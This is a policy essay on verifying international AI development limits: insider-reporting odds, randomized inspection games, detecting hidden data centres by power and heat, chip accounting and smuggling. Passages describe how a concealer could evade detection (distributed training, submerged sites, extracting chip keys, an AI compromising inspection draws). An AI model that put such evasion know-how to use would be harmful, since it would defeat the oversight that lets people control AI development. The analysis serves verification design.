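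Christopher Davis draws the opposite lesson to the one Meselson's map suggests. He argues that the West must learn to think like its adversaries, and that "only superior thinking and planning (not just better technology)" will allow it to survive biological warfare. His own account, however, gives simpler reasons why the West missed the programme. After the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, governments closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and let their experts retire or move to other work. Officials believed that only nuclear weapons really mattered. Soviet leaders were mirror-imaging too, since they could not believe that the United States would be foolish enough to abandon biological weapons. Correcting these errors would have required expertise and attention rather than superior planning.

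The defectors are better evidence that a detector can succeed without strategic intelligence, because they delivered the plan themselves. They also show how late such help can come. Suppose that each of *n* insiders has the same independent chance *p* of reporting a project. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each of 30 insiders has a 1% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one does is about 26%. With 500 insiders it is over 99%. Biopreparat employed far more than 500 people, yet Western governments waited about fifteen years for the defector who revealed its scale. Either very few employees knew enough to be useful, or each one's chance of reporting was far below 1%.

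The number of insiders means little unless they know that the work is forbidden and have a safe way to report it. Soviet insiders probably met neither condition. Employees could seldom travel abroad, and the KGB had departments inside each institute. Officials told scientists that the Americans were doing the same work, and some scientists later said that nobody had told them about the convention. The formula also treats insiders as independent, whereas a government chooses them for loyalty and watches them together.

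### Research on eight chips

AI research can leave even less visible to outsiders than Biopreparat did. Scher calls a cluster of 8 H100e effectively undetectable. Going by the power use of large data centres, it would draw roughly 10 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car and too little for a satellite to detect.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) found that about half of recent innovations needed less than that. For each of 36 innovations, he estimated how much computing the experiments in the original paper used. One of the 36 was the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Its inventors trained all their models on a single machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the computing speed of one H100.

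These figures probably make small-scale research look somewhat easier than it is. Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work showing that an idea still held up in larger models. Among innovations that need significant computing, the hardware used has also roughly doubled each year. If that continues, the median would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028. But researchers with few chips would learn to use them more efficiently, and a ban would give them a strong reason to.

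A small hidden laboratory would also need a large cluster at some point, with the power and cooling that go with it, to find out which of its ideas are worth having. Scher cites practitioners who say that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, and a study which found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. The laboratory might try to run its new method on a declared cluster under an innocent description. Scher suggests that inspectors review the code of training runs on such clusters for methods that are both new and relevant to frontier AI. They can do this by comparing the code with known methods, without knowing who invented the new one or where.

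### Reaching the people inside

Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms for verifying limits on AI research. Twelve apply to declared organisations, five to declared chips, and three to stopping the spread of dangerous models and knowledge. The other eight concern covert projects, and several of these are meant to obtain from insiders the kind of information that Pasechnik and Alibek volunteered.

Scher puts whistleblowers first. A whistleblower programme needs secure and preferably anonymous channels, and it can offer rewards. His model is the programme run by the SEC, the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Baker and colleagues would let employees confidentially see some of their employer's declarations, so that they can recognise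 false statements. They would also have inspectors meet employees regularly in person, which makes it harder to silence anyone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that such programmes could be ready in less than a year.

If these measures raised each insider's chance of reporting from 1% to 5%, the chance of a report from a project with 30 insiders would rise from 26% to 79%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that people in a secret project may be willing to inform because they themselves fear what they are building. Designing the reporting channel requires planning against an opponent, because the designer must expect the state to watch it. Receiving a report requires no such planning, although inspectors must still check it, as Curveball's fabrications about Iraq showed.

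Interviews can reveal a project even when nobody means to betray it, because a group struggles to keep a false story consistent. Inspectors can compare answers without first guessing the truth, though choosing good questions takes some idea of what people might be hiding. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but an official in the room could frighten the researcher into silence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours neutral places and guarantees of safety. The research provisions of another draft treaty, *Article IX*, would also track where researchers with relevant experience work and live. If a dozen of them disappeared at the same time, ordinary records would be enough to show it.

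Search warrants are useful because researchers write things down. Inspectors with a warrant could look through buildings, computers and files for the notes and results of forbidden experiments. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, might approve the warrant. Inspectors mainly need to foresee that the owner will clear the place out if given time, as inspectors in Iraq learned at Abu Ghraib. The rules can allow for this by requiring short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections at any facility, with no right of refusal, but no state has used that provision, so it is unclear how well it would work against a determined government. Inspectors also need a place to search, and they usually have to learn of it from someone else.

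Sting operations demand the most planning. An investigator might pose as a recruiter for a secret project to see which researchers accept, or as a customer who wants to buy chips with no questions asked. Inventing a project that would convince wary people takes much the same work as hiding a real one. But stings can help even if they don't fool the most careful people, because a real covert project will find it harder to recruit once researchers know that some secret job offers are traps.

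Scher also lists polygraphs, which record bodily signs of stress during questioning. He admits that scientists have not established their reliability for screening, and would use the results only as a reason to investigate further. The remaining mechanisms are intelligence gathering on known suspects, searches for unknown ones, and public statements by national leaders that taking part in forbidden research is a serious offence even under orders. Biopreparat's scientists would at least have learned from such statements that their work was illegal. Scher warns that governments could misuse many of these powers for surveillance or political repression, and considers whistleblower programmes among the least intrusive mechanisms.

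### If AI does the research

This all depends on a project having human insiders, and a project that left the research to AI might have very few. Today's projects are large. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the technical reports for several models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These counts exclude people such as the staff who built and maintained the data centres.

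Automation could remove most of the researchers from that count. If a covert project cut its insiders from 30 to 6, each with a 5% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would fall from 79% to 26%, erasing all the gains from a good whistleblower programme. The project could also choose its six most loyal people and watch them closely.

Baker and colleagues reply that leaders would still have to give the orders, and somebody would have to build the data centre and keep it running. Hiding the building might require more accomplices, such as contractors who know how to build underground. But many of these people would know little. An electrician at the disguised cold store could report that it used a surprising amount of power, but probably couldn't say what the machines were doing. Such a report would give inspectors a place to search but wouldn't prove a violation.

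A more speculative idea is to use the AI systems themselves as informants. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require developers to train AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A state could undo or skip that training, but they point out that the people involved could reveal it. This safeguard is weak if two trusted human engineers are enough to do the work. AI informants would work better against a company that rents a model from someone else than against a state with its own.

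The objection about insiders is partly right. It is strongest for a small group that uses AI to develop ideas on a few chips, because there may be no informant or visible site. It is weaker for a project that tries to turn those ideas into a frontier model, because even an automated project must train at scale. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for verification, since they could hold both the experiments and the AI systems that design them.

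## Random inspection: a detection rate that does not depend on outguessing the opponent

An inspectorate may know every place where a violation could happen and still be unable to watch them all. It has to choose which to visit, while the violator tries to predict where it will go. If it chooses at random, it doesn't have to out-plan the violator.

### Inspection as a game

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) defines an inspection game as a mathematical model in which an inspector checks whether another party follows the rules. The inspector wants to deter violations and, if that fails, to detect them quickly and with high probability.

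The theory began with arms control. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) describes an inspector who can examine a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests. Factories also check samples of their output, but their defects aren't deliberately hidden. Dresher's violator may tamper with the whole collection to make a sample less likely to reveal anything. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey of the field, explains that such manipulation turns a statistical test into a game.

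A mixed strategy sets a probability for each available action and leaves the choice to chance. To find the best one, the inspector assumes that the violator knows the probabilities and will respond in the most damaging way, then picks the probabilities that make this worst case as good as possible. On average, the inspector will do at least this well whatever the violator does, which is called the minimax guarantee.

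Suppose that a violator must use one of ten known sites and that the inspector can visit two a month. If the inspector follows a rota that the violator has worked out, and the violator can move or pause its work, the inspector may never catch it. But if the inspector draws two sites at random each month, every site has a 0.2 chance of a visit. Moving doesn't help the violator, because the new site has the same chance. Studying past visits doesn't help either, because each draw is independent of the others. Over a year, the chance that the inspector visits the right site at least once is

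1 − 0.8¹² ≈ 93%.

No other schedule guarantees a higher monthly chance of visiting the violator's site. The ten sites' chances of a visit must add up to two, so at least one site has a chance of 0.2 or less, and a violator who knows the schedule will use that site.

Random inspection is the clearest counterexample to the premise that recognising concealment requires anticipating it. A violator that plans far better than the inspector still faces the same 93% chance of being caught within a year. However, a year may be too long to wait. If the forbidden training run takes three months, the chance of catching it is only 49%, and the inspector would need four visits a month to raise that to 78%.

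Random visits can also do worse than a rota. If the violator can neither move nor pause its work, a rota is certain to reach its site within five months, while random draws have about a one-in-three chance of missing it over the same period. Thousands of chips are hard to move, but their operator could still stop the forbidden work and clear the records before a visit it expected.

### Checking a sample of the chips

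Inspectors can also pick items at random instead of locations. Suppose a country has declared 200,000 chips and secretly moved 1% of them elsewhere. Inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. The chance that all 300 are present is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The country cannot lower that chance by choosing which chips to move, because every serial number is equally likely to be picked.

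If 1% of the chips are missing, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding a gap, whether the stock is 200,000 chips or 2 million. But a hidden project needs a certain number of chips, which is a smaller share of a larger stock. If it needs 2,000, then 1% of a 200,000-chip stock would be missing, but only 0.1% of a 2-million-chip stock. In the larger stock, 300 checks would find a gap 26% of the time, and inspectors would need about 3,000 to reach 95%.

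An owner could replace a missing chip with a dummy that carries its serial number, the kind of tampering Dresher had in mind, so inspectors would have to test that each chip is real. Honest owners also lose chips and make clerical errors. If an honest owner could not account for 0.1% of its chips, 300 checks would turn up at least one gap 26% of the time, so a single gap would justify further investigation but would not prove a violation.

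### When the violator can count the visits

A treaty may allow only a fixed number of inspections, in which case the violator can wait until the inspector has used them all. Dresher studied this game too, and von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves a more general version. With *n* months and *m* inspections left, the inspector should visit this month with probability

*p* = *s*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) / *s*(*n*, *m*),

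where *s*(*n*, *m*) is the sum of C(*n*, *i*) × *b*^(*m* − *i*) for every *i* from 0 to *m*. Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* months out of *n*, and *b* is the penalty for a violation that the inspector catches, as a multiple of what the violator would have gained.

If an inspector has one inspection to use over three months, and the penalty for cheating equals the gain from it, von Stengel's schedule is to visit in the first month with probability 1/4. If there is no visit that month, the inspector should visit in the second with probability 1/3, and if there is still no visit, in the third for certain. Giving each month an equal chance of the visit works worse, because a violator who waits for the visit and then cheats would get away with it two times in three, compared with one in two under von Stengel's schedule.

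Von Stengel proves that these probabilities do not depend on how many violations the other side intends, how much each is worth, or whether some have already gone unnoticed. The inspector therefore doesn't need to know how far the violator's plan has progressed. The proof assumes that the penalty is always the same multiple of the gain and that an inspector who is present during a violation always notices it.

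The inspector can announce the probabilities in advance, a strategy Avenhaus and colleagues call leadership. If a detected violation hurts both sides, von Stengel shows that an inspector does better by committing to the announced probabilities, because the other side then obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. The American ambassador made the satellites less useful when he showed India a satellite photograph in 1995, but an inspector who publishes the odds of a visit loses nothing, provided that the result of each draw stays secret.

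### What the inspector still has to get right

The guarantee covers only the sites on the inspector's list. If the violator builds an eleventh site that the inspector doesn't know about, the chance of detection is zero, however long the inspections continue. American analysts similarly failed to consider calutrons in Iraq. The inspector can lengthen the list, but this spreads the visits more thinly. With twenty sites, the chance of visiting the right one falls to 10% a month and 72% a year.

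Random inspection also can't find sites that are missing from the list. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) classes data centre inspections among the methods that need the inspected state's permission. To find undeclared sites, inspectors need other methods, such as satellite images, customs records and whistleblowers.

Inspectors must also recognise a violation when they visit the right site. If they do so on only half of those visits, the yearly chance of detection with ten sites again falls to 72%. The nuclear inspectors who visited Tuwaitha before 1991 were on the right site, but they checked only the reactors. A concealer's planning can still help here, because a good cover story may fool inspectors even when a random draw has sent them to the right building.

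Somebody must also estimate what each violation is worth to the violator and how much the penalty would hurt. In the three-month example, if the penalty is three times the gain, the right chance of a visit in the first month drops from 1/4 to 1/6. In the ten-site example, a violator who needs the site for one month expects to profit unless the penalty is more than four times the gain. A penalty of less than a tenth of the gain would deter a violator who needs the site for a full year, if that violator believes the other side will impose it.

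The draw needs protection, because a violator who learns the result a day early is as safe as one who knows the rota. The violator could learn it by reading the inspectors' messages or watching their travel bookings, and might predict it if the inspectors use an ordinary computer's pseudo-random numbers, as in Hibbard's game of evader and predictor. An AI that plans the concealment would probably try to compromise the draw instead of trying to outguess the inspectors. The inspectorate's designers can foresee this without knowing who the violator will be, though they would need to keep up with new ways of breaking into computers.

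### Betting on the opponent's habits

An inspector who knows something about the violator can beat the guaranteed detection rate, at some risk. Suppose past cases suggest that violators use site 7 in 60% of months, site 3 in 30% and one of the other eight sites in the remaining 10%. The inspector still has two visits a month. The table gives the monthly chance of catching a violator with these habits, and the chance of catching one who knows the inspector's schedule and uses the safest site.

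| Inspector's schedule | Violator with habits | Violator who knows the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Two sites at random | 20% | 20% |
| Site 7, plus one other site at random | 64% | 11% |
| Sites 7 and 3 every month | 90% | 0% |

The best choice depends on how likely the inspector thinks the opponent is to be clever. The middle row is a reasonable compromise if most violators are careless. Against a state with a capable AI, the first row is safer, since the inspector gains nothing from guessing the state's habits if the state can work out those guesses and avoid them.

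Security agencies already use schedules of this kind. *Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of one against fare evaders on a Los Angeles rail line with 22 stations. On each of 21 weekdays, two officers checked tickets for up to two hours. On 11 days they followed a random schedule calculated from a game that favoured trains and stations with many riders. On the other 10 days, the schedule treated all the options as equally likely, but the officers could adjust it using what they saw and knew. Officers averaged 15.52 captures per half hour with the game's schedules and 9.55 with the others, a statistically significant difference.

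The trial is evidence that a simple model of the opponent, prepared in advance, can beat officers' judgement on the spot. It doesn't compare random inspection with a predictable rota, since both schedules were random. Nobody counted the evaders who got away. Fare evaders are also easy opponents, because the designers could model them as ordinary daily riders and estimate their routes from passenger statistics.

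Because terrorists study security before they attack, the designers modeled them separately from criminals looking for an opportunity. In a counter-terrorism exercise with 80 officers at ten stations, observers rated security higher under the game's schedules than under schedules drawn up by people. But the observers were judging how secure a station seemed, and Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge that controlled experiments against real terrorists are not feasible.

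The US Coast Guard has used a similar system, PROTECT, to schedule patrols in the port of Boston since April 2011. An, Shieh and colleagues (2012), in *PROTECT*, explain that a hired company of risk analysts set the value of each target, based on factors such as loss of life and economic damage. The system assumes that attackers watch the patrols but sometimes make mistakes. In this standard model, called quantal response, the probability that an attacker chooses a target is proportional to

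*e*^(*λU*),

where *U* is what the attacker expects to gain from that target and *λ* measures how carefully the attacker chooses. At *λ* = 0 the attacker picks blindly, and at very high values it always picks the best target. In simulations with errors in the data, schedules based on this model held up better than schedules that assumed a perfect planner.

According to Defense Media Network, the Coast Guard considered the Boston trial a success because it removed patrol patterns that someone could have learned, and because crews exceeded their required number of visits without spending more hours on the water. These are sensible measures, but they don't show how often the patrols would stop an attack.

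### Three inspections or seven

An inspector can use mathematics to plan a given number of visits, but governments have to agree on the number. In August 1960, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the United States suggested 20 on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew the offer and said the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". Khrushchev revived it in a letter to Kennedy in December 1962, with a maximum of two or three, according to the Arms Control Association. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many they needed.

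The difference the four extra inspections would have made depends on how many tests the violator planned. Suppose that 20 tremors a year look suspicious, that inspectors choose among them at random when the year is over, and that an inspection always identifies a test. If one of the 20 was a test, three inspections would find it 15% of the time and seven would find it 35% of the time. If three were tests, three inspections would find at least one 40% of the time and seven would do so 75% of the time. The American number of seven therefore makes a series of tests much riskier, but a state that needs only one test has a good chance of escaping under either number.

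Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, suggested a way around the dispute in his 1963 *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*. He pointed out that 38% of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kurile Islands, a remote chain with no important military installations. He suggested that the United States could accept three inspections a year anywhere in the Soviet Union if the Soviets added two for the Kuriles alone. Wiesner thought this would deter secret tests about as well as a general quota of five.

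The arithmetic supports him. If there were 100 suspicious events a year, distributed like the earthquakes, inspectors could use the two extra visits on the 38 in the Kuriles and the other three on the 62 elsewhere. An event would have a 5.3% chance of being inspected in the Kuriles and a 4.8% chance elsewhere, compared with 5% everywhere under a single quota. Soviet officials would have had to show foreigners fewer sensitive places.

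The idea did not save the comprehensive ban. On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told the American and British negotiators that he would permit no inspections at all, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The treaty they signed in August provided for no inspections and left out underground tests, the kind that would have required inspectors to verify.

### Access that reassures also exposes

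The Soviet complaint about spies was partly a bargaining position, but it reflected a real problem. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather use the information to attack or to build up its own forces. Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements.

Their model shows how much monitoring the first requirement demands. Leaving out the discount they apply to future payoffs, a state will keep the agreement only if

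[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

In this formula *λ* is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, and *τ* is the chance that monitoring reveals the work. *S* is the most that the state can lose if the agreement collapses, *G* is what it gains from the weapon, and *k* is the cost of the work. (This *λ* is unrelated to the one in the Coast Guard's model.) With *S* = 10, *G* = 50 and *k* = 1, the monitors must detect the secret work at least a third of the time if it has a 10% chance of success per period, and at least 87.5% of the time if it has a 20% chance. Faster secret work therefore requires much closer monitoring, which exposes more.

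Coe and Vaynman apply this to Iraq. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, they argue that Saddam obstructed inspectors because he feared the United States would use them to overthrow him, whereas the Iraq Survey Group emphasised his fear of Iran. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also handled Saddam's personal security, so nobody could inspect one activity without learning about the other. If they are right, American officials misread his refusals because they had not considered the risk that honest inspections posed to him.

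States have sometimes found ways to reduce the exposure. When the superpowers negotiated a ban on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it couldn't accept them on its own territory. The negotiators settled on narrower access. At one Soviet factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing technical details of other missiles. Coe and Vaynman also suggest using a neutral monitor that reports only whether a state is complying, though both sides would have to trust it.

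Random inspection makes this problem worse in one respect, because the inspector makes up for not knowing where to look by visiting more sites. In the ten-site example, the inspector makes 24 visits a year, and if the state is honest, every visit exposes an innocent site. An inspector who could rule out six of the ten sites could make one visit a month instead of two and still have a better chance of picking the right site that month, 25% instead of 20%. So strategic intelligence isn't necessary for a guaranteed detection rate, but it could make that rate easier for the inspected state to accept.

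Daley applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to an agreement between the United States and China to declare large AI training runs. Under his proposal, a jointly run secretariat would compare narrow records of chip use with chip inventories, and request access to a site only when the evidence suggested a breach. Chips might also use cryptography to prove how their owner had used them without revealing the training process. Inspectors could use random sampling here too, by re-running a few of the declared computations.

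But Daley warns that an improvement in one part of such a system can create a problem in another. Limiting what inspectors see leaves more doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand further access. Better AI analysis would help inspectors find violations in the same records, but it would also help them infer secrets the records were never meant to reveal. A state might therefore want to give inspectors less data as their software improves. He adds that the country in the lead may refuse monitoring altogether, whatever the inspection schedule, if it expects its advantage to last.

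## Hidden data centres and missing AI chips

Random inspection works only for sites on the inspectors' list. To find an unlisted site, such as the disguised cold store, a detector can search by power supply, heat and appearance from above. It can also count the world's AI chips and look for a shortfall. A detector can start either search without a theory of the concealer's plan, but a concealer can prepare for both.

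### Electricity, and how fast the need for it falls

Electricity use might reveal a covert project, since 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts. An agency could investigate every site on a list that short. But a state could put its chips in one of those 500 under another description, or generate its own power. The US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts. Scher and Thiergart think that setting up hundreds of megawatts in secret would be hard for a state but possible.

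Utility records would show a data centre's high, steady electricity demand, but a state running a covert project may also control the utility that keeps the records.

The power signature also shrinks as chips improve. Suppose that a project needs 500,000 H100e. With H100s it would draw about 650 megawatts, more than any single naval reactor supplies. The computing that chips deliver per watt has been rising about 1.6-fold a year, so after *t* years the same capacity would need

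650 / 1.6ᵗ megawatts.

After four years that is about 100 megawatts, which one large naval reactor could supply. Google's data centre in Omaha shows the trend at a single site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts it at 199,000 H100e and 237 megawatts in September 2026, and projects 904,000 H100e and 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. Power per H100e would fall from about 1.2 kilowatts to 0.44, a reduction of roughly 1.65-fold a year. The 1.6-fold figure also comes from Epoch AI, so this doesn't independently confirm it.

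A concealer benefits from better chips only if it can get them. Half a million hidden H100s will still draw 650 megawatts in four years, if they still work. An agreement that controls the supply of new chips therefore also keeps a concealer from reducing its power signature by replacing old chips with more efficient ones.

Better algorithms are harder to control. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. Combined with gains in chip efficiency, this would cut the power needed 4.8-fold a year, so a training run that takes 130 megawatts today would take about a quarter of a megawatt in four years. That is an extreme case, since a ban on AI research would slow the improvement. Whoever has the most chips also benefits from better algorithms, so the most capable models at any given time would probably still need large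 clusters. Even so, negotiators would have to keep lowering any power threshold in an agreement.

### Reading a site from above

Epoch AI's map of American data centres shows how much outsiders can learn about large sites. According to its *Methodology*, the group finds them through news reports, satellite pictures and its own earlier research. It then studies commercial satellite images, planning permits and company disclosures, and uses models to estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost.

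Cooling equipment is one of the main clues. AI data centres produce so much heat that the equipment extends outside the buildings, usually around the edges or on the roof, according to TechSpot. The cooling capacity also sets a rough limit on the computing inside. For example, fifty chillers that can each remove 3 megawatts of heat could serve at most 150 megawatts of equipment, or about 115,000 H100s. This calculation requires engineering knowledge but no knowledge of the owner's intentions.

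Most of the sites that Epoch AI tracks are not hidden. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* lists 13 of the largest American AI data centres as the hub's initial coverage, and the group has since studied a Huawei data centre at Horinger in China. When xAI put gas turbines for its Colossus 2 data centre across the state border in Mississippi, the researchers spotted them in public satellite images. But they already knew about Colossus 2, and Elon Musk had said how many chips were running. A covert project would not give interviews or apply for permits.

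The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. Joshua Clymer's recognition program is closer to what a search of unknown territory would need. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the four sites it missed had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, and the smallest was a university cluster. A program like this can examine a whole country, but it will also flag innocent buildings. If a country has 50,000 large industrial buildings and the false alarm rate is 1%, analysts would have to check about 500 innocent ones to find a single covert site. They could narrow these down with aerial photographs, which show details a few centimetres across and can be taken from the side. But flying over another country would require either its permission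 or secrecy.

Infrared satellites measure surface temperature, so they can detect a roof or cooling tower that is warmer than its surroundings, but they can't show why it is warm. A steelworks is also hot and already has a large power supply, so a state could install chips in part of one and expect neither the heat nor the electricity use to attract attention. The state could also carry the heat away in water. A flow of about six cubic metres a second, the size of a small river, would absorb 130 megawatts and warm by only five degrees Celsius.

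### Under the sea, underground or in twenty places

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a submerged data centre, which takes water cooling to an extreme, could support a training run on 100,000 H100e, but only under demanding conditions. Heat sensors would probably detect a working site only in very shallow or calm water. Listening for its noise might work better, depending on what access the agreement gives inspectors.

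The builders of an undersea data centre would be much easier to detect than the data centre itself. Few factories can make the pressure vessels, and the ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions over a public tracking system. According to the paper, watching these factories and ships is the most effective way to detect such a project. A captain could switch off the transmitter, but that would itself be suspicious, as it was when Pakistan's seismic station stopped transmitting before the country's 1998 nuclear test.

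A state that builds underground can disguise the excavation as mining and generate its power on site. Technicians can also reach the chips more easily than they could on the seabed. According to the paper, an underground site may be easier to detect than a submerged one once finished, but its construction is easier to hide.

Detecting construction also leaves more time to respond. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Observers who notice the digging might have a year or more before training starts, while those who rely on heat may have only the few months of the training run.

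A concealer can also avoid needing a large site by using distributed training, in which clusters in different places train the same model. Each cluster keeps a copy of the model, processes its own share of the data and calculates how the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, should change. The clusters then combine their changes and continue from the same updated model. Google trained its early Gemini models across several data centres. Scher and Thiergart imagine a state that uses 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each instead of one site with 100,000. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a state could probably hide each one. Even if splitting up the work made training 30% more expensive, a state could afford the difference.

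Traffic between the sites might reveal them, but engineers keep finding ways to reduce it. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, was trained as separate copies that exchanged updates only every 30 training steps, with each update compressed 146-fold. At four bytes per parameter, that would shrink an update from 288 gigabytes to about 2 gigabytes, the size of a downloaded film. Covenant-72B had only about 20 copies and was far smaller than the leading models, so nobody knows how well this would work for a frontier project.

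Spreading out does not always help the concealer, because a detector needs to find only one of the sites to learn that something is wrong. Suppose that a single large site has a 60% chance of discovery. If each of 20 small sites has a 10% chance, the chance that a detector finds at least one is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

In this example, splitting up helps the concealer only if each small site's chance of discovery is below about 4.5%. The calculation treats the sites as independent, though a disguise that works at one may work at all of them. But 20 sites need more guards, technicians and deliveries than one, so more people might talk. Better chips would also help the concealer. After four years of 1.6-fold annual gains in energy efficiency, a cluster of 5,000 H100e would need less than a megawatt, and Clymer's program missed sites of that size.

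### Counting chips instead of buildings

For these reasons Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, although they recommend both. They add that more than 80% of data centres' electricity goes to work other than AI. Inspectors who demanded access to every large data centre would spend most of their time in buildings that aren't used for AI, some of which hold secret government networks. AI chips, by contrast, come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants.

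Material balance accounting can be applied to chips as inspectors applied it to South Africa's uranium. The number of chips produced minus the number sold should equal manufacturers' remaining stock, and the number sold minus the number located should equal the number owners have scrapped. Any discrepancy represents missing chips.

Chips are easier to account for than uranium because they are separate items that can carry serial numbers, whereas some uranium always sticks to the pipes. Unlike South Africa's uranium accounts, chip accounts could in principle balance exactly. In practice, they would have to be extremely accurate to reveal a covert project. If the world had 200 million H100e and inspectors could not account for half a percent of them, the gap would be a million H100e, twice what the 650-megawatt project needs.

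A concealer can falsify the balance in several ways. It can understate how many chips it had when the agreement began, because those were sold before anyone kept a joint record. It can report working chips as broken, unless inspectors insist on seeing the remains. It can also use hardware that the agreement doesn't count. Scher and Thiergart warn that if developers learned to train large models on pooled gaming processors, the definition of an AI chip would have to expand, which would seriously affect privacy. They expect informants or intelligence agencies to notice anyone collecting enough consumer hardware to do this.

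After inspectors have located a chip, they need to know that it stays there. They can count chips in person and leave cameras behind, which requires access but no new technology. MIRI's *Summary* of the report describes another method, which is to time each chip's replies to messages from servers at known places. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within two thousandths of a second is at most 300 kilometres away and can't be in China. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but no amount of planning can make it seem closer, because a signal can't travel faster than light.

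The weakness is the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies. If engineers extract the key, they can leave another device in Singapore to send the replies, then move the chip anywhere. Current chips are not secure enough to prevent a well-resourced state from extracting the key. The concealer's skill in hardware security therefore matters more than its ability to predict the inspectors.

### What smuggling to China has shown

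The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have been evading the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up the public allegations and counts almost 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips by the end of 2025. That is about a quarter of the computing capacity China is estimated to have made itself or bought legally.

Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the total. In the first, American prosecutors allege that employees of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers through another company. Epoch AI counts these as about 141,000 H100 equivalents. The second involves Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, and about 111,000 H100 equivalents. The smallest case involves a college student with six chips.

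The figure could be too high, because courts have not ruled on most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China, or too low, because it includes only discovered smuggling. Allowing for both problems, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had delivered 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It assumes that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of diverted computing, with a median of 25%. Nobody has measured this rate, so Epoch AI based its assumption on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%).

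A second estimate, made as a check from the Chinese end of the trade, used the number of sellers and the amounts they sold. It gave a median of about 700,000 H100e, compared with 530,000 from the diversion cases. The agreement is reassuring, but both ranges are wide.

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had located only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The gap of about 50,000 comes from a material balance, which compares recorded imports with the chips found on site and requires no insight into Megaspeed's plans. It doesn't show where the chips went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that studies illicit networks, found that Megaspeed's ownership is opaque and that its owners may have ties to China.

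The Supermicro indictment also relies on a mismatch, alleging that the company that received the servers had nowhere to store or use so many. American officials stopped shipments to that company long before the indictment became public, but a great deal of hardware had already gone. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025 alone. Investigators who catch a repeat offender can often trace the earlier shipments, which helps them count the chips but not recover them.

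Journalists found much of the remaining evidence by talking to sellers. The Wall Street Journal identified more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. Reselling restricted chips isn't illegal in China, so sellers can advertise openly. C4ADS searched trade records and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia processors, worth only $13.4 million in total, that had passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia.

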